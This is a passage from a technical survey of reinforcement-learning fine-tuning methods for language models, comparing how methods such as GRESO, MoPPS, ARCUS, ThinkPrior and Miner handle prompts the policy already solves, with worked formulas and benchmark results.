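Retirement has a similar problem, because the recorded success rate goes out of date. If the policy later forgets how to solve a retired prompt, the training log won't show it, since the policy no longer answers that prompt. The instability that Xiaomi's team saw is a reason for caution, but it isn't direct evidence of forgetting. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that widespread forgetting didn't occur in their run. Retirement improved average accuracy on 1,000 random problems held out from the same collection, which should include easy ones, though the average could hide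 losses on a small topic.

Periodically rechecking retired prompts takes little compute. Sampling one answer to each of 500 randomly chosen retired prompts uses about 6% as many rollouts as a step with 512 prompts and 16 rollouts each. Doing this every 20 steps adds about 0.3% to the total number of rollouts. If the policy still solves 95% of the retired prompts, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a fall to 90% would be easy to detect. Prompts the policy fails can go back into the main set, where further rollouts will show whether the failure was a one-off.

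## Predicting solved prompts before paying for answers

To avoid wasting compute on answers that filtering would discard, the training program has to estimate each prompt's success rate p before sampling and skip the prompts most likely to give unanimous groups. The evidence that takes the least extra compute is the verifier's record of earlier answers, which the run produces anyway. But that record comes from older versions of the policy, and it has no entries for prompts the policy hasn't tried.

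Knowing p exactly would still leave some waste. A prompt with p = 0.9 produces both all-correct and mixed groups, and the program can't skip the all-correct groups without also losing the mixed ones.

### GRESO: skipping after repeated unanimous groups

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, introduced GRESO, which doesn't estimate p at all. For each prompt, it counts the unanimous groups since the last mixed one. If there have been z of them, it skips the prompt with probability

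1 − q^z

where q is an exploration rate. With q = 0.5, the program skips a prompt half the time after one unanimous group and 87.5% of the time after three. A mixed group resets the count to zero.

GRESO keeps separate exploration rates for all-correct and all-wrong prompts and adjusts both after every step. If at least 8.3% of the sampled groups were all-correct, it lowers the rate for all-correct prompts by one percentage point, and otherwise it raises it. The threshold for all-wrong groups is 16.7%. Zheng and colleagues chose this split on the intuition that hard prompts become more worth exploring as the model improves, and they leave the search for better splits to future work.

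The method still discards unanimous groups after generation and refills the batch, so it is a form of dynamic sampling that uses less compute. It also bases the size of each refill on how many groups are missing. If the batch lacks 60 groups and 40% of groups have been unanimous so far, it draws 125 prompts, which is the expected 100 plus a 25% margin.

GRESO relies on unanimous prompts staying unanimous. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over 90% of the prompts that were unanimous in one pass through the data had also been unanimous in an earlier pass. About 20% of previously unanimous prompts later gave mixed groups. However, about 80% of all groups were unanimous late in training, so a large overlap would occur by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where GRESO kept the share of mixed groups above 70% while the share under dynamic sampling fell to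 about 20%.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DAPO's problems plus MATH, 1,000 steps took 88 hours with GRESO and 178 with dynamic sampling. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.5% with GRESO and 57.8% with dynamic sampling. GRESO used 6.3 million rollouts and dynamic sampling used 13.1 million, but Zheng and colleagues count rollouts only up to each run's best checkpoint, so part of the difference may come from when that checkpoint occurred. On two 1.5-billion-parameter models, GRESO cut training time by just under 30%.

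The total time saved depends on the share of the run spent generating answers. That share was 88% in the 7-billion-parameter run with dynamic sampling, but Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with shorter answers. At 49%, GRESO's 2.4-fold speed-up of generation would make the whole step only about 1.4 times as fast.

### MoPPS: a distribution for each prompt

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates p itself. Its method, MoPPS, represents the current estimate of each prompt's p as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of correct and wrong answers. Each prompt starts at Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every success rate is equally likely.

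If the policy then gets eight out of eight right, the program adds 8 to the first parameter and 0 to the second. The result is Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 0.9 and leaves a 5% chance that p is below 0.72.

To choose a batch by Thompson sampling, the program draws one random number from each candidate's distribution and takes the prompts whose numbers are closest to 0.5. A draw from Beta(1,1) has a 20% chance of landing between 0.4 and 0.6, while a draw from Beta(9,1) has a 1% chance. The program therefore seldom picks a prompt that looks solved, but it still can.

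Because the policy changes, MoPPS also discounts old evidence. At each visit, it updates the first parameter to

λ × (old value) + (1 − λ) × (starting value) + (new correct answers)

and updates the second in the same way with the wrong answers. The decay factor λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the prompt at Beta(9,1) now gets four right and four wrong. The first parameter becomes 4.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 9 and the second 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 5, which gives a mean of 0.64. Without discounting, the result would be Beta(13,5), with a mean of 0.72, which is further from the latest result of one half.

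Discounting also limits how certain the estimate can become. With λ = 0.5, the estimate for a prompt that the policy always solves approaches Beta(17,1), however often the prompt comes up.

On mathematics, MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling with about a quarter of the rollouts. Qu and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH and averaged each model's scores across five benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 51.8% with MoPPS after 737,000 rollouts and 52.0% with dynamic sampling after 2.9 million. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 62.2% with MoPPS after 287,000 rollouts and 62.4% with dynamic sampling after 1.15 million.

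Random selection with the same number of rollouts as MoPPS reached 48.6% and 59.3%. Some of that gap may come from instability, because performance with random selection collapsed during training on MATH. The paper's suspected cause is a loss of variety in the answers.

MoPPS also helped PPO, which has a critic. With one rollout per prompt, accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 62.3% to 69.1%. PPO doesn't use a group baseline, so the gain can't come from avoiding zero group advantages. The gain is consistent with the earlier result that the expected gradient shrinks toward zero near p = 1 under any unbiased baseline.

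### KGPS: a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter tracks a quantity that changes between measurements by storing an estimate and its variance, P. Between measurements it increases P, since the quantity may have changed. When a measurement with variance R arrives, the estimate moves a fraction P/(P + R) of the way toward it, and P shrinks by the same fraction. A new measurement therefore moves an old or uncertain estimate more than a recent, precise one.

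Okonkwo and colleagues describe KGPS as applying such a filter to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). They point out that this scale is awkward for solved prompts. The log-odds measured from eight answers have a variance of about 1/(8p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 12.6 at p = 0.99. If all eight answers are correct, the measured log-odds are infinite.

The paper's own method, ARCUS, instead tracks the angle arcsin √p, which runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1.571 at p = 1. On this scale, the noise is about the same for easy and hard prompts. An untried prompt starts at 0.785, or p = 0.5, with a variance of 0.206. ARCUS treats a group of eight correct answers as a measurement of 1.571 with a variance of 1/16. The estimate moves 77% of the way to that measurement, reaching 1.388, or p = 0.97, and its variance falls to 0.048. One standard deviation below the estimate is p = 0.85.

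The experiments compared several selectors over 300 policy updates on DAPO's training problems, with 256 prompts per update and eight sampled answers per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Method | Rollouts relative to GRPO (1.5B, 7B) | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, random prompts | 1.00, 1.00 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
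| MoPPS | 1.00, 1.00 | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| KGPS | 1.00, 1.00 | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| GRESO | 1.97, 1.71 | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Dynamic sampling | 2.94, 2.41 | 36.5% | 45.7% |

KGPS came within 0.2 points of dynamic sampling with 34–41% of the rollouts. GRESO needed only half as many rollouts as dynamic sampling, but nearly twice as many as MoPPS for about the same accuracy. ARCUS did best on the smaller model, scoring 37.6% with 1.25 times as many rollouts as GRPO, but its developers had more reason to tune it than the alternatives. Apart from ARCUS, no method gained more than two points over GRPO.

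### The chance of a mixed group as the target

MoPPS looks for prompts near p = 0.5. An alternative is to rank prompts by the chance that their next group will be mixed, which is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If p is known exactly, both rules put prompts in the same order, because the chance of a mixed group falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, prove this, and Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, make the same point. The rules do differ in how strongly they prefer one prompt to another, which matters if the program samples in proportion to the score. For G = 8:

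| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | p(1 − p), relative to its maximum | Expected σ, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 84% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 64% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 36% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 4% | 6% |

The last column is the average of GRPO's multiplier σ, including the zeros from unanimous groups. The chance of a mixed group falls more slowly than this average because a group with seven correct answers out of eight counts as much as an evenly split one. Sha and colleagues justify using this chance as a sampling weight by showing that it is proportional to the expected sum of squared advantages. But a 7–1 group has less signal than a 4–4 group with the same sum, so the weight is somewhat too high for nearly solved prompts.

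The two rules can rank prompts differently when p is uncertain. Suppose one prompt is untried, at Beta(1,1), and another has had 11 correct answers out of 16, at Beta(12,6). Their means are 0.50 and 0.67, so a rule that selects the mean closest to 0.5 selects the untried prompt. But averaged over each distribution, the chance of a mixed group of eight is 78% for the untried prompt and 93% for the other. The untried prompt's chance is lower because its flat distribution puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 1, where mixed groups are rare.

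Averaging predicts the next batch better but explores less. It gives uncertain prompts a lower score, even though trying them would reduce the uncertainty.

Selecting prompts before generation, unlike discarding unanimous groups afterwards, changes what the training optimises, because it gives some prompts more weight than others. Okonkwo and colleagues show that a bell-shaped preference centred on a success rate of p = 0.5 makes GRPO approximately maximise a smoothed count of the prompts with success rates above one half. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0.9 to 0.99 then counts for less than under random sampling, which may be a drawback if the model has to be reliable on easy questions.

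### Prompts the policy has never tried

At the start of a run, every prompt has the same Beta(1,1) distribution and the same 78% score, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. With a large dataset and a short run, it may never try most prompts twice.

ThinkPrior gets its first estimates of each prompt's success rate from a smaller model. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers each prompt 16 times, and the verifier marks the answers. Because these answers come from a different model, they count as only about four observations, so a prompt with 12 correct answers out of 16 starts at roughly Beta(3,1). ThinkPrior then ranks prompts by the chance, averaged over this distribution, that a group of answers will include both correct and incorrect ones. It updates the counts with the policy's own answers.

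Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 60 steps on 250 MATH problems, with eight prompts per step and groups of eight. In the first ten steps, 14% of groups were unanimous with their method, compared with 38% for random selection, 41% for GRESO and 43% for MoPPS. GRESO and MoPPS had almost no history to use at that stage. In a larger comparison with 16 runs per method, the smaller model's estimates cut early unanimous groups by 55% compared with the same selector starting from Beta(1,1). Final accuracy on MATH-500 differed by only 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 3.5).

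Combined with dynamic sampling, ThinkPrior reduced the number of answers the policy generated per run from 8,256 to 7,381, or 10.6%, with the same average accuracy of 60.5%. But the first estimates required 4,000 answers from the smaller model, and each run saved only about 875 answers from the policy. If both models' answers are equally long and compute scales with model size, the savings offset the compute used for the first estimates after about two runs on the same problems.

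Ellison and colleagues try to predict how p will change. Their method, Aperture, first trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts for six passes. The original model and this "probe" model then each answer every prompt four times. A prompt's score is the chance of a mixed group at the probe's success rate, multiplied by the drop in the chance of an all-wrong group from the original model to the probe. With G = 8, a prompt whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41, and one whose rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores 0.001, because it is heading toward all-correct groups.

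This score mostly addresses prompts that the policy fails. A prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 rarely gave all-wrong groups, so it scores only 0.004 and gets nearly the same weight as a solved prompt. Yet over 90% of its groups are mixed throughout. To keep such prompts in training, Aperture spreads a quarter of its sampling evenly over the whole dataset.

On 17,398 mathematics problems, Aperture raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 53.4% to 67.2% for Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5% for the smaller model and from 48.1% to 49.7% for the larger one. The probe and its evaluations used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run. The smaller model matched the best accuracy of random sampling after 68.5% of training and the larger one after 62.4%, so they needed about 17% and 23% fewer rollouts to reach that accuracy, even counting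 those used by the probe and its evaluations.

### Giving prompts different numbers of rollouts

Instead of leaving a prompt out, the program can sample a few answers and then decide whether to continue. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called AERO. It has a nominal budget of 16 answers per prompt and samples eight first. It stops there if all eight are correct, but if all eight are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the shared budget runs out.

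AERO still trains on four of the eight answers in each all-correct group. It replaces the group's mean reward of 1 with a smoothed estimate of 0.9, which makes the advantages slightly positive, as a stored success rate would.

With the same nominal budget, AERO used 48% less compute than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 47% less on a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy was the same or slightly higher. Much of the saving probably comes from the policy update, since AERO trains on an average of 4.6 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. The result therefore doesn't show how much compute AERO saves by sampling fewer answers to solved prompts.

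Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, take the opposite approach in their main example. They divide 16 rollouts among four prompts, one at a time. Two prompts give mixed answers after two rollouts each and get no more. The other 12 rollouts go to the two prompts whose answers still agree, including one that the policy keeps solving. The program looks up each decision in a table computed before training. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO with the same total budget.

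For a solved prompt, those extra rollouts seldom produce a wrong answer, so they would be better used on a new prompt of medium difficulty. Extra rollouts on a prompt that the policy nearly always fails likewise seldom produce a correct answer, but there is more reason to keep sampling because the policy still has nearly everything to learn from that prompt.

The number of rollouts a solved prompt receives therefore depends on what the allocation optimises. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues consider one goal, maximising the lowest reward variance in the batch, that pulls rollouts toward solved prompts. Another, maximising the number of prompts with at least one correct answer, gives a solved prompt no further rollouts after its first success. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proposes starting with a few rollouts per prompt and adding more where the reward variance is highest, which also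 moves rollouts away from solved prompts.

When rewards are 0 or 1, stopping as soon as the answers disagree changes how much weight a prompt gets but not the expected direction of its update, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the rewards. This is because the correct and wrong answers are still random samples of the policy's correct and wrong answers, respectively.

Zhai and Wang's method, Selective Rollout, uses the content of the rollouts instead, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. It applies to agents that act over many turns. In simulated household tasks of at most 30 turns, it compares the action sequences in each group of eight rollouts after turn 10. For each pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the sequence length. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, it stops those rollouts and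 drops the group from the update.

On 100 groups that Zhai and Wang had already collected with Qwen2.5-7B, this rule would have stopped 7 of the 14 all-correct groups, 10 of the 25 all-wrong groups and 4 of the 61 mixed groups. The four mixed groups all began with the same drawer-by-drawer search, so the rule could systematically remove one kind of task. It would have saved 14% of the generated action tokens, and a third of that saving would have come from solved prompts. In the four pairs of training runs mentioned earlier, the rule cut total time by 10.7%, with no significant change in success on unseen tasks.

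### Prompt Replay: returning to prompts that worked

A program can also skip prediction and reuse prompts that recently gave useful groups. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores prompts with an observed success rate between 0.25 and 0.75 in a buffer and takes those closest to 0.5 first. The policy writes new answers each time. A prompt must wait 10 steps before it can return and leaves the buffer after 15 reuses. Up to three quarters of each batch comes from the buffer, and the rest is fresh prompts.

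Baroian and Berger tested Prompt Replay on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B with two sets of mathematics problems, using 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. It reduced the number of unanimous groups. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose faster than the baseline's at first, but then levelled off, and the baseline caught up. They attribute the plateau to settings that reused prompts too aggressively.

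That explanation is plausible, since 24 of the 32 prompts in a batch could be repeats. But the same curve would appear if better selection sped up learning without raising the final level. Distinguishing the two explanations would require more varied settings and longer runs. In either case, a comparison that stopped early would have overstated the benefit.

Baroian and Berger also warn against testing such methods only on Qwen2.5-Math models, which can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. In their tests, results from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't carry over to other model families. Much of the evidence for GRESO, KGPS and ThinkPrior comes from Qwen2.5-Math models.

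### When a stale estimate locks a prompt out

Like retirement rules, predictors stop the policy from answering the prompts they exclude. A predictor may wrongly mark a prompt as solved because one group of answers happened to be all correct, or because the policy has since forgotten the solution. The policy then generates no wrong answers that would correct the mistake.

ThinkPrior is especially prone to this problem. If the smaller model solves a prompt 16 times out of 16, the starting distribution is Beta(4.001, 0.001), and the averaged chance of a mixed group is about 0.1%. The program always takes the highest-scoring prompts, so it would almost never select this one, even if the policy being trained often got it wrong. The same would happen to a prompt the smaller model never solves, which is arguably worse because the policy may have a lot to learn from it. Using a larger constant than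 0.001 would reduce the problem in both cases.

Random exploration reduces the risk. GRESO always leaves some chance of trying a skipped prompt again, but that chance shrinks with each unanimous group. With an exploration rate of 0.1, it is 10% after one such group and 1% after two. MoPPS relies on random draws, but it discounts old evidence only when it samples the prompt again. If it never again samples a prompt whose estimate is Beta(9,1), that estimate stays the same however much the policy changes.

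The Kalman filter in ARCUS handles this better because it increases the variance of every estimate before each update, even for unsampled prompts. The longer a prompt goes untried, the less its old result counts against it. ARCUS also shifts the estimates upward as the policy improves. Without this shift, a selector tends to pick prompts that were moderately difficult but have become easy.

Reserving part of each batch for random prompts is simpler and doesn't depend on the predictor being right. Baroian and Berger do this partly to guard against forgetting, since training only on prompts from the buffer would do nothing to keep the policy good at solved problems. Aperture draws a quarter of each batch evenly from all prompts, which has the same effect. Over eight passes' worth of training, that quarter includes each prompt twice on average, whatever its score.

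Results from other prompts can also update an estimate. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces MoPPS's separate distributions with one small network, GPS. It predicts p from a numerical representation of the prompt's text and a summary of the run so far, even for prompts the policy has never tried. If the policy gets better at geometry, the estimates for unsampled geometry problems can also rise. The paper reports up to 69% fewer rollouts than selection methods that test prompts by sampling answers, with equal or better accuracy. *BOTS* similarly uses results from selected tasks to infer the difficulty of the others, and combines this with Thompson sampling.

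Qu and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor using the whole history is at least as accurate as the best one using only a prompt's own results. A trained network may be less accurate than that best possible predictor. If its predictions are wrong for a whole topic, it could exclude every prompt in that topic, so it is still worth choosing a small share of the batch at random.

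## Ranking correct answers against each other

A training program can also keep all-correct groups and give their answers a second score. If eight correct answers get different second scores, some are above the group's mean and some below, so the group produces an update. The second score can be an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the policy's probabilities. It can also come from a judge, a language model that assesses the answers. Other methods use a learned reward model or favor variety among the answers, and the next section covers their results on solved problems.

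In GRPO, groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers already supply the whole expected gradient of the success rate, so ranking correct answers against each other doesn't recover anything lost on average. It adds an extra training goal, making some correct answers more likely than others. This can improve accuracy only if the preferred answers use reasoning that also helps where the policy still fails.

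### Miner: a bonus for unlikely correct answers

Jiang and colleagues propose Miner, a method that rewards correct answers the policy was unlikely to give. They consider these answers fragile because the policy could easily have taken another path, and they want training to make the successful path more likely.

Miner measures how unlikely an answer was by its average negative log-likelihood:

s = −(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ

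Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability of the t-th token under the policy that sampled it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

The program subtracts the group's mean score and replaces negative results with zero, so only answers that are less likely than average get a bonus. At each token, it multiplies the bonus by (1 − pₜ)², which leaves almost nothing for tokens the policy was sure of. Four correct answers with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and get these advantages:

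| Score | Score minus mean | Bonus | At a token with p = 0.99 | At a token with p = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.048 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.095 |

Miner doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, which would amplify tiny differences. On a trivial sum, the four scores might be 0.002, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.006, making the bonuses 100 times smaller than in the table. Prompts whose answers are all near-certain therefore have little effect on training.

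Finally, the program sums the absolute advantages of all tokens in the batch's mixed groups, and sums the bonuses in its all-correct groups the same way. If the bonus total exceeds 0.15% of the mixed groups' total, the program scales the bonuses down to that level.

This very small share understates the effect on the gradient. The bonuses are all positive, so they don't cancel as the advantages in a mixed group partly do. They also go mostly to uncertain tokens, where the gradient of the log-probability is larger.

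Miner works roughly like an entropy bonus that applies only to prompts where every answer is correct. If it used the total negative log-likelihood instead of the average, and left out the token weights, the cap and the step that removes negative values, its expected update on a prompt with p = 1 would point exactly along the gradient of the policy's entropy over whole answers. This is because that gradient equals the average of −log π(y) ∇log π(y). Because Miner removes the negative values, its update doesn't push confident answers down directly, but they still lose some probability when the others gain it.

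### What Miner gained

Jiang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models for one pass through DeepScaleR's mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives average Pass@1 (the accuracy of a single sampled answer) and Pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k samples). They used k = 128 for the four competition sets and k = 16 for the two larger ones.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Miner | Pass@k, GRPO | Pass@k, Miner |
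|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0% | 45.6% | 70.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.7% | 47.1% | 70.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.8% | 48.9% | 73.3% | 78.5% |

Miner did not outperform GRPO in every comparison. On AMC 2023, the 8-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 was 70.4% with Miner and 73.9% with GRPO. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@k was 60.0% with Miner and 63.3% with GRPO, a difference of one problem out of 30.

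Miner also improved average Pass@1 by 2.2 points on OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model with extra mathematical training, and by 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 with medical questions. The medical gain is the smallest of the five, although that run had a much larger share of all-correct groups than the Qwen3 runs. If Miner's benefit came from recovering wasted groups, the medical run should have gained more. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the tasks and models differ.

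The size of the gain on the 4-billion-parameter model is also uncertain, because it depends on the cap. Pass@1 was 42.4% with a cap of 0.10% instead of 0.15%, and 41.2% with a cap of 0.20%, almost the same as GRPO. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slow convergence with the smaller cap and interference with the main objective with the larger one. Differences between training runs could also explain much of the difference. The gain averaged over the three caps is 2.1 points. Jiang and colleagues used the 0.15% cap for the two larger models without tuning it again, so those gains are better evidence.

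In the Qwen3 runs, Pass@1 rose by more than five points in the last 30 of 314 steps. Entropy had climbed for most of the run and fell quickly once accuracy began to jump. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a long period of exploration that eventually improved accuracy. They continued the Miner runs for a second pass, and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, but they didn't extend the GRPO runs, so it is unclear whether those would have caught up.

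They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Full Miner | 45.6% | 74.9% |
| Without token weights | 44.3% | 72.8% |
| Without the cap (crashed) | 40.3% | 70.1% |
| Fixed bonus of 0.05 for every correct answer (crashed) | 35.7% | 59.5% |
| GRPO | 41.0% | 70.7% |

The scores for the two crashed runs come from checkpoints saved before the crash, so those models had less training.

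A fixed bonus doesn't rank the answers. Like the positive advantages from a constant baseline, it pushes the policy in the right direction on average while p is below 1. At p = 1 it adds only noise, and each update reinforces whichever answers the policy happened to sample. Over many steps, this can reduce the variety of answers, which fits the large fall in Pass@k.

The fixed bonus was probably also much larger in total. Suppose mixed groups contain twice as many tokens as all-correct ones, with an average absolute advantage of 0.8. A bonus of 0.05 per token then comes to about 3% of the mixed groups' total, or 20 times Miner's cap. The paper doesn't state whether the cap still applied. If it didn't, the comparison can't show whether the harm came from not ranking the answers or from too large a bonus.

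Miner needs no extra rollouts, and its calculations lengthen each step by less than 0.05%. However, the policy update has to process the all-correct groups, which it could otherwise skip.

### Is uncertainty "necessary and sufficient"?

Jiang and colleagues' results support neither part of their conclusion that using the policy's latent uncertainty is "both necessary and sufficient" for efficient and scalable training.

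Training can be efficient without using the policy's token probabilities as a score. MoPPS avoided most of dynamic sampling's rollouts using only the verifier's record of right and wrong answers. Tournaments between answers also produced large gains without this score.

A small bonus for unlikely correct answers improved average accuracy in all five settings tested, but the evidence does not show that uncertainty is a sufficient training signal on its own. Two other methods that use uncertainty scored below GRPO in the same experiments. UCAS, which adjusts advantages according to the policy's confidence, scored 39.4% on the 4-billion-parameter model and 41.7% on the 8-billion-parameter one. A method that adds a bonus for high-entropy tokens scored 39.0% on the smaller model. Miner itself crashed without its cap, and with the cap, nearly all of its advantages still come from the verifier.

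### RL-ZVP: token entropy as the advantage

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, use the entropy at each token instead. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups alone and gives the token at position t in a unanimous group the advantage

- α Hₜ if every answer is correct
- −α (H_max − Hₜ) if every answer is wrong

where Hₜ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution at that position, H_max is the highest such entropy in the same answer, and α is usually 0.1. In a correct answer, a token at a position with an entropy of 2 gets +0.2, and one at a position with an entropy near 0 gets almost nothing. In a wrong answer whose highest entropy is 3, those two tokens get −0.1 and −0.3. Le and colleagues want to reinforce the choices that set the course of a correct solution, and to leave the policy free to revisit such choices after a failure.

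RL-ZVP gives a likely token and an unlikely one at the same position the same advantage, whereas Miner gives more credit to the unlikely one. RL-ZVP also doesn't compare answers with each other, so it reinforces every correct answer.

On a prompt the model always answers correctly (success probability p = 1), RL-ZVP's expected update is zero, apart from small effects of answer length and of updating several times on one batch. RL-ZVP weights each token by the entropy at its position, which depends only on the preceding text and not on the token sampled, so the weighted updates average to zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution does. At p = 0.9, the expected update isn't zero, because an all-correct group contains only the choices that led to success. The update then resembles the ordinary policy gradient with extra weight on uncertain positions.

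The experiments used two Qwen3 base models and six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 31.1% with GRPO and 33.9% with RL-ZVP on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 49.9% and 55.1% on the 8-billion-parameter model. With the same number of gradient steps, dynamic sampling reached 32.9% and 49.6%, although it used about 2.5 and 5.3 times as many rollouts, respectively. On a different training set, RL-ZVP's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.6 and 3.2 points.

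Much of the gain on the larger model probably comes from all-wrong groups. At the start of that run, the policy solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch. GRPO's accuracy fell sharply during the first 200 gradient steps, but RL-ZVP's did not.

An ablation on the smaller model tested the two kinds of group separately. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 46.8% with GRPO, 47.8% when RL-ZVP used only the all-correct groups, 47.3% with only the all-wrong groups, and 49.9% with both. The one-point gain from the all-correct groups alone could easily be luck, because about 70% of the full method's three-point gain came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, and Le and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each of these benchmarks.

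The results also depend on α. Accuracy was 46.8% at α = 0.05, no better than GRPO, and 45.8% at α = 0.3. Replacing the entropy formula with a flat advantage of +1 or −1 gave 46.9%. A flat bonus therefore did no harm here, but a much smaller one preceded a crash in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The two setups differ in many ways, including the penalty for all-wrong groups, and the conflicting results make it hard to say how dangerous a flat bonus is in general.

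### Rewarding confidence

Some methods do the opposite of Miner and prefer correct answers that the policy gives with confidence. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, add two such terms to the correctness reward. One measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the final answer:

(1/|A|) [log p(A | Q, T) − log p(A | Q)]

Here Q is the question, T the reasoning, A the final answer and |A| its length in tokens. The other term is the average log-probability at a small set of critical tokens, where entropy is high and training has noticeably changed the policy. A correct answer scores higher when the policy was more confident at those tokens. *EP-GRPO* similarly rewards tokens in correct answers when the policy has become more certain of them than the reference model is.

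Chen and colleagues found that their measure of reasoning differed between answers in over 95% of unanimous groups. A continuous measure will almost always differ between answers, so this doesn't show that the differences are useful. They also put the combined reward through GRPO's usual formula, which amplifies even tiny differences in an all-correct group.

They report an average of 55.4% on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. But they took the baseline numbers from other papers, so differences in training setup may account for part of the gap. Miner and this method push in opposite directions at uncertain tokens, yet both papers report gains over GRPO. So either at least some of the gains come from something other than the stated preference, or the best preference depends on the model and the stage of training.

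He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what rewarding confidence does over time. They studied training without any answer labels, where the policy's own signals replace the verifier. A common version rewards each rollout whose answer matches the majority answer in its group. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for one round gives that answer the probability

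p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer at 60% would go to 80% and then to 92%. Real updates move only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that, if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. The formula contains nothing about correctness, so the same thing happens if the majority is wrong. They call this sharpening, because training amplifies preferences the model already had.

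A majority vote can't separate the answers in an all-correct group, since they all agree. Rewarding log-probability can separate them, but it also sharpens the policy toward answers it already favors. Suppose a policy solves a problem by one of two correct methods, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training rewards log-probability, with a KL penalty of weight 2 toward the current policy, the best new policy raises both probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescales them, giving 0.65 and 0.35. Rewarding negative log-likelihood instead, as a simplified version of Miner would, changes the power to 0.5 and gives 0.55 and 0.45. Repeating the first update eventually leaves only the more likely method, while repeating the second moves the two toward equal probability.

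In He and colleagues' experiments, label-free training on about 17,000 problems at first matched training with correct labels. Later, real accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Nearly every run eventually declined across the five intrinsic rewards and four training settings they varied. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Rewards for raw probability tended to produce very short answers, while rewards for low entropy often produced answers padded with repeated tokens.

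They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, with low entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the preference flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

This analysis gives reason for caution about confidence rewards in all-correct groups, but it doesn't show that they must fail there. The verifier has already confirmed the answers, so sharpening can't directly reinforce a wrong majority. If the policy starts to fail such a prompt, its groups become mixed and the correctness reward provides a signal again. However, confidence rewards still reduce variety in all-correct groups and still create incentives to shorten or pad answers. Both effects can also spread through the shared parameters to harder prompts, where a method the policy rarely uses may be the only one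 that works.

### SCOPE-RL: a judge that labels each step

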